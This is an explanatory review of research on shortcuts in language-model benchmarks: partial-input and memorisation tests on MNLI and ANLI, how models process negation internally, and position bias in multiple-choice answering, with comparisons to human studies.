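R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on intact items, s_pert is accuracy on damaged ones, and c is chance accuracy. An R of 100 means no loss of accuracy, and 0 means accuracy fell to chance. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 87.8% on MNLI after fine-tuning and 72.8% with the nouns removed. With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so R = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72.

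The comparison dataset was ANLI, built in three rounds by writers who had to find hypotheses that fooled strong models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis do poorly on it.

| System | R on MNLI without nouns | R on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
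| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The models and the kind of damage were the same in both cases, so the difference must come largely from the datasets.

Most of these figures include a correction, because damaged input pushes language models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of intact MNLI items and to 87% of those without nouns. Where Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had the models' scores for each possible answer, they subtracted each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest, which removes a constant bias towards one answer. Without the correction, DeepSeek's R on MNLI would be 22 instead of 49.

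Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, is the exception. It kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. It may have been working from whatever content was left, but the evidence for this is weak. Grok returns no answer scores, so its figures are raw accuracies, which can greatly understate R, as DeepSeek's case shows. Mistral Large 3 is the only other language model scored this way, and it has the next smallest gap between the two datasets. Grok also saw only the first 400 items of each task, so an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about five points either way, or roughly 13 points of R on MNLI. Finally, Grok is a single model, and its reasoning cannot be switched off for comparison.

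### Memorised items or familiar cues

MNLI has been online since 2017, so a model might do well on damaged items because it saw the originals in pretraining. If so, damage should lower its accuracy less on items that occur in the pretraining data than on items that don't.

The pretraining data for the OLMo models is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% of MNLI's. (ANLI took these premises from Wikipedia.) The models had therefore probably seen more of the text on which they were less robust. The researchers also made 80 comparisons between items whose premises they had found and the rest. Seven showed a statistically reliable difference, but not all in the same direction, and chance would produce about four. Two indirect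 tests, of how well models predict a masked word and the probability they assign to an item's rarest tokens, didn't single out MNLI either.

These checks have gaps, because the search would miss a paraphrase and nobody outside the companies can search the training data of GPT-4o or Grok. The researchers therefore wrote 368 new items, using sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 as premises. Two models that were not part of the test wrote the hypotheses for most of the items. The models wrote 168 in the style of MNLI, with its instructions and examples, and 148 under instructions that excluded the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items pair older and newer versions of Wikipedia sentences. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the intended label.

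No model can have memorised these items, but the MNLI-style ones contain the familiar cues. A classifier trained only on MNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items and 41.9% of the cue-free ones.

| What the researchers deleted | R on MNLI-style items | R on cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

With the nouns deleted, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. Deleting everything except nouns and verbs removes function words such as "not" and "no", and all seven models tested this way (all but Grok) then kept less on the MNLI-style items. Memorisation can't explain either result. The differences are small for some models, such as DeepSeek's 53 against 49 without nouns, and most items had only one volunteer's label. But within each test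 the difference went in the same direction for every model, and Grok behaved like the rest on these items.

The results on the older MNLI items agree in part. When nouns were removed, Qwen and the two OLMo models lost less accuracy on items that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve than on other items. When function words were removed, they lost more on those items. Most of the hosted models, such as Mistral and Grok, showed no such difference without nouns, and GPT-4o showed the opposite difference. The study does not explain this.

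The reversal is weaker evidence for a shortcut than the result without nouns. "Not" is a cue, but it is also part of what a sentence means, so if a contradiction depends on a "not", even a model that understood the pair perfectly would fail once the word was removed. Understanding is a less convincing explanation for why models do much better than chance on MNLI without nouns, because a reader can no longer tell what either sentence is about.

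A model can also answer correctly without part of an item because it learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar test on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages. Without the passages, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the questions' wording did no better than always answering "yes", so the models were probably relying on biology learned in training.

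### Whether models ignore what they could ignore

When the part of a question that carries its meaning is removed, a model can only use cues and background knowledge. This doesn't show that the model would ignore that part if it were there. A student who has to pick an answer without seeing the question will also look for the odd one out, but may still read the question in a normal exam. To find out whether a model ignores part of a complete question, researchers have to change that part and leave the cue in place.

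In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose mostly items that a model could label from the hypothesis alone, then rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks an ox through a green field, but follows from the edited one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old label and be wrong. On 300 edited SNLI items, a RoBERTa model was right 76–90% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

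*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger automatic test with more mixed results. The researchers replaced each premise with a random one, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right label, and counted how often models gave up an earlier answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". Models fine-tuned on MNLI did so in 47–82% of cases, so they often kept an answer that the premise no longer supported. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a dataset with much weaker hypothesis cues, did so in 97–100% of cases.

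Without any examples in its prompt, GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the MNLI items. With nine examples this fell to 62%, even though more examples made it more accurate on ordinary items. Adding mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data of another model, T5-large, raised the share of items on which it changed its answer from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its accuracy at 89.3%. Reliance on the hypothesis therefore seems to depend heavily on what the training data or the prompt rewards. However, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would also pass this test.

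Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 multiple-choice questions in pairs with the same two options but opposite answers, so a model that ignored the questions could only guess. Twelve models ranked almost the same on this set as on the original benchmark. It is therefore unlikely that some had ranked higher by reading only the options, but all of them could still have used the options to a similar degree. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) suggests that strong models do use the options, together with the question. Across 15 benchmarks, large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than when they answered the same questions without options.

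On the new items by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, every language model labelled 93–98% of the intact cue-free pairs correctly. If the models had been using cues instead of inference, their accuracy should have dropped towards 33%, as BERT's dropped to chance on the mirrored arguments. However, the pairs are free only of known cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well, and it solved 15% of the SNLI items that it had previously got wrong. Tests that use one sentence at a time cannot detect such a cue. But it would have to be very strong to explain scores above 90%, so the models of 2026 can probably draw these fairly simple inferences, even though a benchmark like MNLI seldom requires them to.

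## Failing to apply "not"

Models that complete sentences or answer questions often give the same answer with the word "not" as they would without it. A classifier trained on crowdworkers' sentences can instead give "not" too much weight by treating it as a sign of contradiction.

### Early tests with a missing word

Kassner and Schütze documented this failure to apply "not" in BERT and other language models of the time in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019). They compared the words the models filled in for factual sentences with and without a negation. The larger version of BERT filled in "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and it completed "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog".

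The researchers also compared how a model ranked all the possible words with and without the negation. For most models and sets of facts, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.85. Some correlation is unavoidable, because most words fit neither sentence. The researchers therefore also compared BERT's rankings for pairs of affirmative sentences about different subjects, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. Inserting "not" usually changed BERT's rankings less than changing the subject did. The top guess was less stable than the overall ranking. On the largest set, with about 20,000 facts, the larger BERT kept the same top guess in 45% of cases, and one version of ELMo, an older network, kept it in 89%.

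BERT could learn what "not" does when its training required it. Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT on artificial statements, half of them negated, that applied adjectives such as "good" or "bad" to made-up subjects. It correctly completed about 90% of the statements from its training data, but only 20% of those it had to infer. It did as badly on the affirmative ones as on the negated ones, so this failure was not specific to negation. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT to label statements as true or false, it labelled every new one correctly. They suspect that predicting missing words teaches a model to copy from similar sentences, and the sentence most similar to a negated one is often affirmative.

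Missing-word tests have a weakness, however. A model trained to predict text should complete sentences the way people do, and people mostly deny things that someone might have believed. They rarely write, for example, that a beagle is not a type of bicycle. A false completion may therefore reflect what usually follows "not" in print as well as a failure to understand the word.

### Sensitive to "not" but still wrong

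Two studies from 2026 looked inside newer models to see how they process "not". Zhou and colleagues used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". These partly avoid the problem with missing-word tests, since hardly anyone writes that an animal that is not an amphibian is a frog. They wrote 81 questions by hand, had GPT-4 expand the set to 162, and put each question into four wordings, making 648 pairs. Each pair has an affirmative prompt P₊, a negated prompt P₋, and one correct answer to each, y₊ ("frog") and y₋ ("dog").

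A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. If ℓ_P(a) is the score of answer a after prompt P, the gap between two answers is

Δ(P; a, b) = ℓ_P(a) − ℓ_P(b)

The researchers defined two measures:

- **Negated accuracy** is the share of pairs for which Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) > 0. The model has to score "dog" above "frog" after the negated prompt.
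- **Sensitivity** is the share of pairs for which Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) > Δ(P₊; y₋, y₊). The model only has to favour "dog" more, relative to "frog", than it did after the affirmative prompt.

A model can be sensitive to "not" and still answer wrongly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores "bird" at 9 and "dog" at 4 after "An animal that can fly is a", but scores "bird" at 7 and "dog" at 6 after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The difference between the scores has fallen from 5 to 1, so "bird" has gone from about 150 times as probable as "dog" to about three times. The model has responded strongly to "cannot", but its answer is still "bird".

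Six open models with roughly 7 billion weights often behaved like this. All were base models, which have had no instruction tuning. The last column gives accuracy on negated prompts after the researchers switched off attention in the later layers. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
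| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Accuracy on negated sentences was still only 53–64% when the researchers averaged the scores of several correct and several incorrect answers, so the choice of answers doesn't explain the low accuracy.

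The training history of OLMo 2 suggests that a negated accuracy of about 50% does not come from guessing. In copies of the model that its developers released from different stages of pretraining, negated accuracy fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. The model was already sensitive to negation at an early stage. One would expect an early drop if the model first learned which words go together and only later learned to let "not" override some of those associations.

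High sensitivity doesn't prove that a model understands "not". If "not" merely made the model less certain of everything, the gap between "bird" and "dog" would also shrink, and the model would count as sensitive. Zhou and colleagues showed that the shift was larger than for random word pairs, but a general loss of certainty could produce the same result, since random pairs have no consistent gap to shrink. Better evidence that these models process negation comes from their internal workings.

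### The heads that promote the associated answer

Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to what they call shortcut attention heads. These heads, in the middle and later layers, promote words associated with the concept in the prompt, even when "not" comes before it. For instance, they promote "bird" when the prompt contains "fly".

To test this, the researchers let the attention heads at the end of the prompt read only from their own position and from the first token, which carries no meaning. The heads could then no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Models already direct 64–80% of their attention to these two places, so the change is less disruptive than deleting the heads. The researchers tried applying it from different starting layers through to the end of the network. The best starting layer was always in the second half, such as layer 17 of 32 in Llama.

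The ablation that was best for negated prompts left accuracy on affirmative prompts close to its normal level. If it had worked only by weakening associated answers everywhere, the model would have got many more affirmative prompts wrong. The layers before the ablated ones were therefore mostly enough to produce "bird" for animals that can fly, and the ablated layers on balance lowered accuracy for animals that can't.

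The researchers separated the two mechanisms in Llama by switching off attention in only a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when these layers were around layer 14, rose when they were around layer 17, and hardly changed when they were much later. This is good evidence for the competition reading, though it leaves open whether such interference counts against the model's competence. The rule that competes with the shortcut is still far from reliable. Even with the best ablation, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, although they got nearly all the affirmative ones right.

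### Building "not Y" or suppressing "Y"

A network might correctly complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways. It could make animal names in general more likely and then make amphibians less likely, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a separate representation that makes mammals and birds more likely, which they call construction.

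In the first few layers of Llama and Mistral, attention carries information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier could identify negated prompts almost perfectly from the activations at that position. The middle layers then carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate activations directly into scores for words. The middle layers raised the score of "solid" after "not a gas", "America" after "not in Asia", and "inland" after "not near the ocean". Another language model checked the ten highest-scoring words in each of nine layers. For more than 80% of the prompts, it found at least one word related to "not Y". For just over 30%, it found words related to "Y" among those whose scores were lowered most. The researchers conclude that the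 models both construct a representation of "not Y" and suppress "Y", but that construction is more important.

The comparison between 80% and 30% probably exaggerates the difference, because the checker needed only one match among up to 90 words, and far more words are related to "not a gas" than to "gas". The evidence for the last step, in which MLPs turn the constructed representation into an answer, comes from few cases. The researchers examined about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable components for eight of them. One component promoted "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source.

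### Asking what is not the capital of Spain

Yoon and colleagues tested more recent models on a much larger and more varied set. They took questions from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A language model removed about 17% of the results as ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning, leaving 105,048 examples.

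The researchers first checked whether a model answered a question correctly, and then whether its answer changed when they negated the question. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 48.0% of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 60.3%. Of the eight models, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate and the largest Gemma 3 had the highest. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city instead of Madrid.

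The failure also occurs with facts that models haven't memorised. One of the reasoning benchmarks asks about invented people, whom the models can know only from the accompanying documents. The eight models changed only 25–43% of their correct answers on this benchmark.

Yoon and colleagues don't state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering, so these rates can't show whether writing out the steps would help. Three of the researchers checked samples of the questions and of one model's answers, but they didn't test people on the questions, so the study doesn't show how often a person would repeat "Madrid".

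A human comparison would matter here because the questions are strange, and the model that filtered them had instructions not to reject a question for being unusual in conversation. Someone who hears "What is not the capital of Spain?" may take "not" for a slip of the tongue and answer "Madrid" to be helpful, and a model trained to follow requests might do the same. "By no means" is harder to mistake for a slip, but the averages combine all four forms. The rates therefore show that models often fail to follow the literal question, not necessarily that they fail to understand "not".

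### A correction that is too weak

Yoon and colleagues examined how four of the open models, mainly the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, arrive at a different answer when a question is negated, using questions where the model had successfully changed its answer. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the negation first affects "the capital of", the words that specify the kind of answer. Its effect then reaches the end of the prompt in the middle layers.

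The change it makes there is much the same for every question. The researchers averaged this change over many questions and subtracted the average from the activations for a negated question. This returned Gemma to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. The same operation had much less effect in Llama and Qwen, so this part of the account may not hold for all models.

In the later layers, three things happen:

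- Attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" read less from the word "Spain".
- Other heads raise the scores of cities in general.
- Some neurons in the MLPs raise particular cities, such as "Paris".

Setting a small number of these heads and neurons to the values they had for the question without "not" brought back the original answer in 56% of cases.

The replacement answer depends little on which answer the model has to avoid. Within a category such as cities or sports, negation tends to push the model towards the same few answers. This works well unless the answer it is pushed towards is the excluded one. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when it was also their most common answer to negated questions of that kind. Part of this difference may come from how it was measured, since an answer that a model keeps repeating also becomes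 its most common one. But interventions on the neurons and activations in Gemma support the same conclusion.

When Gemma repeated its original answer, the same changes were present but smaller. One attention head gave 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in ordinary questions. In negated questions, that share fell to 9% when Gemma succeeded and to 17% when it failed. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons stopped the repetition in about 41% of failures. Cutting off the information that the retrieval heads get from words like "Spain" stopped it in only 5%.

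Yoon and colleagues conclude that models fail when the correction is too weak to override the original answer, which would explain why they repeat confident answers more often. In a further test, however, the retrieval heads in all four models supported the original answer no more strongly in failures than in successes. Confidence predicts repetition, but the researchers have not shown that stronger retrieval causes it.

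Their training experiment better supports the idea that the correction is weak. They took the shift in scores that "not" already produced in Gemma, enlarged it until another answer scored clearly higher, and trained the model to match the result. After training on one factual benchmark, Gemma changed 85% of its correct answers in response to "not" on the other five, up from 47%, and its scores on general tests barely moved. The training targets were little more than a stronger version of the model's own response to "not", so that response must usually have been in the right direction.

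Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers raised the rate by a similar amount, but the fine-tuned model gave a small set of stock answers. When the original answer was also its most common alternative, it changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before fine-tuning. As with BERT and passives, the extra training had partly replaced one shortcut with another.

### What people do with "not"

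Zhou and colleagues write that construction agrees with research on the human brain. Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with people. They cite accounts in which people use the original answer to work out what to exclude. The human research needed to judge these claims is divided.

According to the two-step account, a person who reads "the door is not open" first represents an open door and then replaces it with a closed one. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) reviews an early experiment by Ira Fischler and colleagues that supports this account. The experiment measured the N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is less expected. "A bee is not a truck" produced a larger N400 than "A bee is not an insect", even though only the first sentence is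 true. At that moment, the readers' brains responded as if "not" were absent, much as BERT did with birds.

Context can remove the delay. Haase and colleagues also describe a study by Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg, who used sentences in which negation serves a purpose, such as "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous". False sentences produced the larger N400 with or without a negation, so readers took account of "not" immediately, which they didn't do when the negation served no such purpose. *Looks at what isn't there* reports further evidence against the two-step account. As people listened to negated sentences in Croatian and English, they never looked more towards the place of the negated state of affairs than towards that of the actual one.

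People also suppress what they negate. *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* (Beltrán, Liu and de Vega, 2021) reviews experiments in which participants read a sentence and then respond to a single word from it. After reading that Maria bakes bread but no cookies, they respond more slowly to "cookies" than to "bread". In studies that varied the delay before the word, this difference was absent immediately after the sentence and appeared about a second later. Suppression therefore doesn't distinguish the models from people. However, the review also lists studies that found no suppression, or the reverse, depending on the context.

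The most detailed evidence comes from *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), which both groups cite. In the study, 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" and moved a mouse to a point on a scale from "bad" to "good". About half a second after the adjective appeared, the mouse moved towards "good". It turned towards "bad" about 200 milliseconds later but never went as far as it did for "bad" itself. A second group of 55 people, who received no feedback on their answers, showed the same pattern.

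The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 26 people. They trained a classifier to distinguish adjectives like "good" from adjectives like "bad" in phrases without "not", and applied it to phrases with "not". It still recognised "good" in "not good", though briefly less clearly than in "really good". If the brain had turned "not good" into "bad", the classifier would have recognised "bad" instead. Zuanazzi and colleagues also rule out a change to some other representation, and conclude that "not" weakens the representation of the adjective.

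Zhou and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people construct a negated representation, but the brain recordings favour something closer to suppression. The mouse movements do end on the opposite side of the scale. However, Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) point out in *"Not" in the brain and behavior* that the brain response to "good" might stay similar simply because readers see the same word. They also caution that the method suits adjectives with clear opposites better than nouns, verbs or whole sentences.

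### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Both studies find that "not" shifts the scores away from the original answer, that models both suppress that answer and promote alternatives, and that the shift is often too small. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shortfall to separate heads that push towards the original answer, while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the correction itself. These explanations could describe the same conflict, since the heads that retrieve "Madrid" for ordinary questions also work against the correction when "not" fails to suppress them. Nobody has checked whether the two studies identified the same kind of head.

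Their tasks differ in a way that could favour different mechanisms. When a prompt asks for an animal that is not an amphibian, the concept to exclude is already in the prompt, and the model can combine it with "not" without recalling a particular amphibian, such as a frog. The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid, so the model would have to recall Madrid and then reject it to exclude it deliberately. Recalling an answer makes the model more likely to give it.

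The number of alternatives matters too, at least for people. Orenes (2021), in *"Looking at" Negation*, describes an earlier experiment in which people looked at coloured figures while they listened. If they knew that a figure was either blue or yellow and then heard that it was not blue, they eventually looked at the yellow one. If it could have been any of four colours, they looked at the blue one. In a later version with printed words, they looked at "no blue" in preference to "blue". People seem to replace the negated idea with its opposite when there is only one alternative, but to keep the idea and mark it as false when there are several. Some of Zhou and colleagues' prompts have few alternatives, such as the states of matter other than gas, while others have thousands, such as the cities that are not the capital of Spain.

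The two studies also used different models, with Zhou and colleagues studying base models and Yoon and colleagues studying instruction-tuned ones. Only Llama 3.1 8B appears in both, in different versions, and it is one of the models in which removing Yoon and colleagues' average negation signal had little effect.

Neither comparison with people is close, because the human experiments measured how people understand a sentence someone else has completed, or where they place a phrase on a scale. None asked people for an example of something that is not the case. A person asked for a city other than the capital of Spain might also think of a favourite first, and then check that it isn't Madrid. Yoon and colleagues did not find this check in the models.

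If they are right, part of what looks like the correct rule is a shortcut. Giving the usual alternative whenever a question contains "not" works for most questions but fails when the usual alternative is the excluded answer. Some of the evidence for construction could have the same explanation. A model that produces "America" after "not in Asia" may have combined "not" with "Asia", or it may produce "America" whenever a prompt rules out a continent. "Inland" after "not near the ocean" is harder to explain as a stock answer. Researchers could test between the two explanations by excluding each member of a category in turn, such as solids, liquids and gases, and checking whether the middle layers promote different words each time.

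## Answer position and option labels

The shortcuts described so far all depend on an item's wording. Position bias is a change in accuracy caused only by where the correct answer is placed. A model with this bias may choose an option because it comes first or is labeled "(A)", regardless of its content. This differs from answering without the question, where a model does use the content of the options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), three models answered legal questions from the options alone, and their scores barely changed when the researchers placed the correct answer equally often in each position.

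If a test spreads its right answers evenly over four options, always choosing "(A)" scores 25%, the same as guessing. A bias toward one position therefore matters mainly when it is combined with some knowledge of the answer.

### How a label becomes more likely

A model that answers with a label is predicting a token, so anything that raises the token's probability also raises the answer's. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt's worked examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. When the examples were three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

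To expose the preference, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A". A model with no preference would give "positive" and "negative" a probability of 50% each, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 62%. The preference mostly shifted all the scores in one direction. With another prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive, but it would have been right 94% of the time if it had answered "positive" only when that label's probability was at least 68%, a threshold the researchers found using the test answers. The scores distinguished positive reviews from negative ones much better than the model's answers did.

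### Letter or place

In an ordinary multiple-choice test, "A" is always the first option, so a preference for the letter "A" looks the same as a preference for the first position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two preferences in 20 models. In one version, they shuffled the letters, so the first option might be "B". In another, they removed the letters, so the model had to choose an option by its text.

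"Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors" measured accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the letters in their usual order, 5.1 with the letters shuffled and 1.0 with no letters. This suggests the model mainly preferred certain letters, because shuffling would have spread a preference for position across all four letters and lowered the standard deviation more.

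The results for other models were less clear, and Llama-30B still had a marked preference without the letters. Removing the letters also changes the task, so they may not account for all of the difference. For the open models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole answers, which usually lowered accuracy.

The favoured letter varied from model to model. Moving every right answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53% to 68%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41%. An instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38% when the right answers were all at A and 69% when they were all at D. Models of different sizes trained on the same data also had different preferences, so the frequency of each letter in that data can't be the whole explanation.

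A letter preference could take effect after a model has settled on an option. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on the activations of two small models, then reassigned the letters without moving the options. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's place in the list, but not its letter. They could identify the letter only in later layers, close to where the model gives its answer. The questions were easy, and the study examines how models find the letter, not why they favour one.

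### Moving the right answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured position bias in newer models. They ran MMLU four times, with every right answer at A, then at B, C and D. If a_k is the accuracy with the right answers at position k, the gap is

Δ = max a_k − min a_k

The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the gap combines the preference for a letter with the preference for a place.

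One question from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows what the gap measures. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The model chose A when "heat" was there. It still chose A when they rotated the options so that "heat" came second, third and fourth, which put "electrical", "solar" and "light" at A in turn. In these three orders, "heat" had a probability of 44%, 44% and 32%, and the option at A had nearly all the rest. The wrong options had substantial probability only when they were at A, so averaging each option's probability over the four orders would give "heat".

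As an invented example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly whatever the order of the options, and choose A for the other 40. It scores 100% when the right answers are all at A and 60% when they are all at another position, a gap of 40 points. If it instead chooses A on ten of those 40 questions, B on ten, C on ten and D on ten, it scores 70% at every position. The gap is then zero, although its answers to 40 questions still depend on the order of the options. A small gap therefore rules out only a strong preference shared across questions.

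These are the gaps that Li and colleagues report, in percentage points. The models were not in their long-reasoning modes, and "steps" means that the prompt asked for a chain of thought:

| Model | English, direct | English, direct, five examples | English, steps | English, steps, five examples | Chinese, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 |
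| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model does stand out, and most gaps for the larger ones are in single digits. But among those larger models, the gap doesn't shrink steadily with size. Without examples or written steps, Qwen3-235B has a gap of 12.1 points and Qwen3-8B only 6.6. They also describe the effect of worked examples on the largest models as marginal, but GPT-5.2's gap rises from 3.6 to 8.1 points when examples are added to the written steps.

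The results are even more erratic in other languages, and a model's gap in English poorly predicts its gap in them. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, which is far too large to be chance, even though these tests used about a tenth as many questions as the English ones. Its average over Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish is 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-32B has a gap of 2.6 points in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic.

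### Models that reason first

Li and colleagues also describe reasoning models as "nearly immune to position bias". For multiple-choice questions, their evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in their reasoning modes, and they plot those results without giving the gaps. DeepSeek-V4's gap was already only 1.5 points with ordinary written steps, so reasoning mode could reduce it only slightly.

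*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides better support. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, once in the original order and once with the options shuffled. The six stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, went from right to wrong or the reverse on only 0.5–6.2% of questions. The two small models did so on 25–30%, with about as many gains as losses. A position preference could also produce that balance, because shuffling moves right answers towards a favoured letter about as often as away from it, but Ku takes it as a sign of random variation. Two other results are better evidence for Ku's interpretation. No model chose some letters significantly more often than others, and the small models gave the same answer all five times on fewer than half of the questions even when the order stayed the same.

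Ok and colleagues made a similar check on three recent OpenAI models, which had to reply with a single letter. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6% of its answers when the researchers reordered the options and 1.7% when they repeated the question unchanged. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed reliably more answers after reordering, 21.0% against 16.8%. Without the repeated questions, nearly all of this variation would have looked like sensitivity to order.

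Reasoning seems to reduce position bias less when no option is objectively right. According to *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models consistently favoured the last reply when judging which one people would prefer, but position affected them much less on factual questions. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position affected the economic choices of all four small models more when they explained their reasoning first. One explanation is that reasoning reduces position bias by working out which option is correct, which it can't do when there is no correct option.

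### Where people guess

People have position habits too, though mostly different ones. Attali and Bar-Hillel's *Guess Where* (2001) found that people answering an isolated question prefer the middle positions to the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. People who write such questions put the right answer in the middle about as often. The habit is much weaker in real tests, because people spread their answers across the positions. On a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers fall in the two middle positions, compared with about 50% if there were no preference.

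Bar-Hillel (2019), in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, attributes this to strategy. A test resembles a game of hide-and-seek, in which the first and last places are too conspicuous to hide something well. People ordering from a menu, where nothing is hidden, slightly favor the first and last dishes.

Test-takers do not always favour the middle options. In *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items*, Dartnell, Toledo and colleagues (2022) varied the order of the options for 195,715 people taking a national test in Chile. Five-option questions were slightly easier when the right answer was at A than when it was at E. They were also easier when the most tempting wrong answer came well after the right one. Order therefore seems to affect people who weigh the options as well as those who guess.

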